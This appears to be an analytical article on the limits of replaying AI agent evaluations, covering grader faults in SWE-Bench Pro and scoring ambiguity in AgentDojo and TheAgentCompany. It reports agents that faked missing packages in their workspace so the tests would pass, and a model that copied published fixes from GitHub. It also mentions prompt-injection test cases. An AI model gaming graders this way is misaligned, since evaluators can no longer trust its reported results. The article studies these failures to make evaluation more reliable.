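All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the company has seen the recorded pass and thinks the agent has a 0.70 chance of meeting the specification. A replay that uses the model's recorded replies matches with probability 0.99, and the other 1 percent covers crashes and restoration errors. Those have nothing to do with which item the agent refunded, so the probability is 0.99 whether or not the agent meets the specification. The result is

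0.99 × 0.70 / (0.99 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.30) = 0.70.

Ten matching replays would also leave the probability at 0.70. A pass from a second evaluator can raise it, depending on how often that evaluator passes an agent that doesn't meet the specification.

| Test with a good result | Chance of that result if the agent meets the specification | Chance if it doesn't | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
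| Replay | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Second evaluator with its own view of the run | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Second evaluator that shares the first one's blind spot | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The ledger check belongs in the last row because it also ignores which item the agent refunded. Separately written checks can still share an error, just as the independently written programs failed on the same inputs.

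A replay is more useful to someone who doubts the record. Suppose the company thinks there is a 0.10 chance that the shop misreported the pass. It estimates that the agent has a 0.70 chance of meeting the specification if the pass is genuine and a 0.40 chance if it isn't, for a weighted average of 0.67. A replay that rules out misreporting raises the estimate to 0.70, and further matching replays can't raise it higher.

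The equal probabilities in the first row apply to a replay with recorded replies. In a live rerun, an agent that often misunderstands complaints may fail more often than a good one, so a pass is slightly stronger evidence that the agent understands them. It still isn't evidence that the agent avoids mistakes the evaluator doesn't detect.

### Errors that a replay can find

Within those limits, replays can find errors. Alongside their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Ding and colleagues ran a second study using patches for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks. For each task, the agent receives written instructions, and hidden tests are used to grade its patch. The benchmark's maintainers publish patches from several agents with their verdicts. Ding and colleagues replayed 112 patches recorded as failures, and nine passed every time. They didn't establish why, so the original verdicts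 may have been wrong or the original environment may have differed.

Another of those recorded failures passed once and failed every other time, even though the settings in the passing run were effectively the same. Someone who ran it only once could have recorded a pass by chance. In a follow-up study, a crash in one project made even the developers' own fix, which served as the reference solution, fail one of three ordinary runs.

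A replay can also expose an unrecorded dependency. In one task, the tests had to download something, so the reference solution passed whenever the necessary packages were available and failed every run without a network connection. A replay reveals such a dependency only if its environment lacks something the original environment had.

Comparing copies of the same incomplete record won't reveal what is missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's check detected all 45 deliberate changes they made to fields stored in their snapshots, but it can't detect a field that the snapshots omit. The replay guarantee in *Proof of Execution* likewise covers dependencies that a replay can recompute or load from a snapshot, but not random or changing inputs that nobody captured.

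### Correct patches that fail and unfinished ones that pass

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a coding task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. In the notation above, E and S must agree on every possible patch, not just on the recorded one.

Benchmark builders usually check that the reference solution passes and that an empty patch fails. In October 2026, Ding and colleagues showed how a grader can accept the reference solution and still reject other working solutions.

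The experiment concerned projects written in the programming language Go. Each project lists the outside packages it needs and the version of each. A grader with no network access has to store those packages beforehand, and one way is to store the versions the reference solution uses. But another patch might solve the problem with a different version of a package. The grader can't build that patch, so the patch gets the same verdict as a wrong answer.

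Ding and colleagues chose 11 tasks whose reference solutions change the list of packages. With the network turned off, the reference solutions failed on eight of the 11. With their packages stored, they passed on all 11, so the usual check would have approved the grader. The researchers also tried 15 other patches that had already passed the benchmark's tests. Six of them, from four models, failed all three runs but passed all three once the grader also had the packages they needed. For one task, three models had each added a version of the same library that the reference solution didn't use.

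Each of the six patches received the same verdict in every run with the grader's stored packages, so a replay would have confirmed the rejection even though those packages caused it. The original acceptance shows only that the patches had passed the tests, not that they were correct.

The tasks were hand-picked, so six in 15 isn't an estimate of how often this happens. In a broader sample, turning the network off caused no rejections among the 59 patches whose grading it could have affected. If those patches were independent, the upper 95 percent limit on the rejection rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or about 5 percent. The problem could therefore be rare and still matter to a team that trains models on these verdicts, because a correct solution would receive the same reward as a failed one.

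Other faults are in the tests and instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

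OpenAI found that some tests require details missing from the instructions, and some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour, so correct work fails. Other tests check too little, so unfinished work passes. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least ten must come from broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

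*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit that puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent. That count is narrower because it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, which may explain part of the difference.

Dan and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. One task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions say to use an application's folder name when its own name can't be read. Two agent setups therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". In another task, the agent must add functions that read from and write to a temporary store. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a read function that never finds anything and a write function that does nothing would both pass.

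No earlier setup had solved the first task. Once the instructions said to remove ".app", all five systems that tried the task solved it. A replay would have reproduced the old failures exactly, and a reader could easily have mistaken that consistency for a limit on what the models could do.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Of these 480 changes, 228 mainly concerned grading files or the test environment and another 15 only improved the wording without fixing a defect, so the total isn't a second estimate of how many tasks were broken. The repairs to instructions are better evidence. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every earlier setup had failed 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

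### When an agent fakes a missing package

The agents in those examples were trying to do the task, but an agent can also pass by changing the conditions under which the grader works.

SWE-Bench Pro's original harness ran the tests in the same isolated workspace that the agent had just used. In Dan and colleagues' runs, some agents that couldn't download a package made a fake one in the workspace, outside the patch they submitted. The models Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling all did this. Their patches passed the tests in the agent's workspace but failed when Dan and colleagues applied them to a fresh copy of the project.

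A replay that restores the whole workspace would also restore the fake package, so the patch would pass again. Applying only the patch to a clean workspace would show that it depends on a package it doesn't contain. An evaluation team should therefore save the full workspace, so that it can explain the original verdict, and also grade the submitted work in a clean one. Dan and colleagues inspect the patches too, because a fake package inside a patch would be carried into the clean workspace.

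Some passes are misleading even in a clean environment. Before Dan and colleagues cut off access to the internet, a leading model copied the published fix word for word from GitHub, a site that hosts code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those passes remained. A copied fix is correct code, so replaying the patch would not reveal a problem. The error is treating the score as a measure of what the model can write by itself, and the evidence of copying is in the transcript.

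### Two rankings from the same outcomes

People can agree on what happened in each run and still disagree about how to combine the results. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests whether an attacker can control an agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Its targeted attack success rate is the fraction of those cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

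Qin and Tong took the saved outcomes for three models and applied five scoring rules. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Scoring rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks as a share of the published cases | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| The same share over all available runs | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average of the rates for each group of tasks | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
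| Only cases in which the agent also completed the user's task | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Rate for the worst group of tasks | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Claude comes first under every rule. Gemini beats GPT-4o mini under the first three and loses to it under the last two. Replaying any row would reproduce its numbers exactly, so replays can't determine which model is second.

Qin and Tong write the possible answers to a question as a set:

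I_q(D, F) = {q(V(f; D)) : f ∈ F}.

Let *D* be the saved outcomes, *F* the set of scoring rules under consideration, V(f; D) the scores under rule *f*, and *q* the question. All the rules in *F* give the same answer when *q* is which model is safest, but they give two different answers when *q* is the full ranking. Someone who wants the safest of the three models can therefore choose it without settling on a rule, while someone choosing between the other two has to decide what they mean by safe.

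The rules don't have equal standing. The first follows AgentDojo's own definition. Qin and Tong proposed the last three and mark them as disputed. Their main analysis uses only the first two, which agree on the order. The fourth rule also has an obvious weakness, because an agent that failed the user's task whenever an attack succeeded would score zero, even if every attack succeeded.

The results for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks, are harder to dismiss because Qin and Tong accept both scoring rules in their main analysis, and the winner depends on which rule is used. With partial credit, a run with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 percent over 34 tasks, and a run with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 22 percent. If only finished tasks count, Sonnet wins by five tasks to four.

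### If the test is the specification

Some people would reply that the executable test is the specification, because code doesn't have the vagueness of written requirements. On this view, whatever passes the test is correct by definition.

This works if everyone who relies on the verdict has accepted the test and wants nothing beyond what it checks. A programming contest can define the winner as whoever passes the most tests. For a small mathematical function, a test may cover every possible input, as with the 256 inputs to the encryption circuit in *EPOCH*. And if the shop had promised only to add one 30-dollar row to its table, the agent would have kept that promise.

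But the second company wants an agent that refunds damaged items. If it accepts the test as the definition of success, it can't conclude from a pass that the agent does anything the test doesn't check.

Ding and colleagues' six patches are also a problem for this argument. Each patch failed the tests with one set of stored packages and passed the same tests with another. If the tests alone were the specification, each patch would both meet it and violate it. The specification would also have to include the packages and network settings, but few people would define a correct bug fix as one that uses the same library versions as the reference solution.

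It is also unfair to judge an agent by a requirement that nobody gave it. Agents in SWE-Bench Pro see the instructions but not the hidden tests. In 119 of the repaired tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. Dan and colleagues usually fixed this by adding the requirement to the instructions and leaving the tests unchanged, which partly supports the objection. They then asked a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, to write a solution from the revised instructions. They kept the revision only if that solution passed, which is evidence that the instructions and the tests agree. When the fault was in the tests, they discarded the task.

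He and colleagues' work also shows that people make mistakes when writing the test. One paper in their collection claims that one measure predicts accuracy better than its rival on four named datasets, and the data support this. The rival does better on a fifth dataset, which the claim excludes, so a test that covered the whole table would wrongly reject the claim. A test can also use the wrong measure or check only an easier part of the claim. He and colleagues therefore have a separate reviewer compare each test with the claim before it runs. Only 54 of 243 claims ended up with a test that passed this review and had all the data it needed.

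### Marking old runs with a new evaluator

A better objection is that rescoring a saved run seems to test the specification. The company can write a check that compares the refunded item with the item in the complaint, apply it to the shop's record, and get a fail without a model call or a new order.

The new information comes from applying the new evaluator to the saved run, not from repeating the old verdict. Because the company keeps the shop's run but replaces its check, this is a reproduction that is independent in one respect. In the invented calculation, the new evaluator belongs with the second evaluators, and its value depends on whether it shares the first one's blind spot.

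Such rescoring has corrected real verdicts. SWE-Bench Pro's old grader couldn't apply its hidden tests if the agent had edited one of the same files, which correct patches sometimes had to do. Claude Opus 5 and another model lost 44 runs this way. In one of Dan and colleagues' examples, the repaired grader passed an unchanged patch that had failed for this reason. Dan and colleagues also found errors in two published papers by checking the text against the papers' own tables, and both papers' authors confirmed the errors. In a separate test, ARATest detected all 553 errors that the researchers had planted in tables, while two versions of a language-model judge, given the same evidence, detected 342 and 319.

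Rescoring can only use saved data. If the shop had kept the amount of each refund but not the item number, the new check would have nothing to compare. The company should decide on the new check before it sees the results, as with a comparison rule.

A new requirement can call for new behaviour as well as a new check. Suppose the shop decides that the agent must ask which item arrived damaged before it refunds anything. The old run can show that the agent didn't ask, but the record contains no answer, so it can't show what the agent would have done with one. The repaired task about Mac applications has the same problem. Agents wrote the old patches from the old instructions, so marking those patches again wouldn't show what agents would build from the new ones.

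How much one rescored run can settle also depends on whether it passes or fails. He and colleagues prove that if a claim covers every case, one recorded counterexample violates it, no matter how many more cases somebody adds. A pass is less conclusive, because the next case may fail. The kettle refund therefore refutes "the agent always refunds the damaged item", if the record is accurate and the new check reads the complaint correctly. If the shop claims only that the agent gets 95 percent of refunds right, one wrong refund is compatible with the claim, and testing it takes many more orders.
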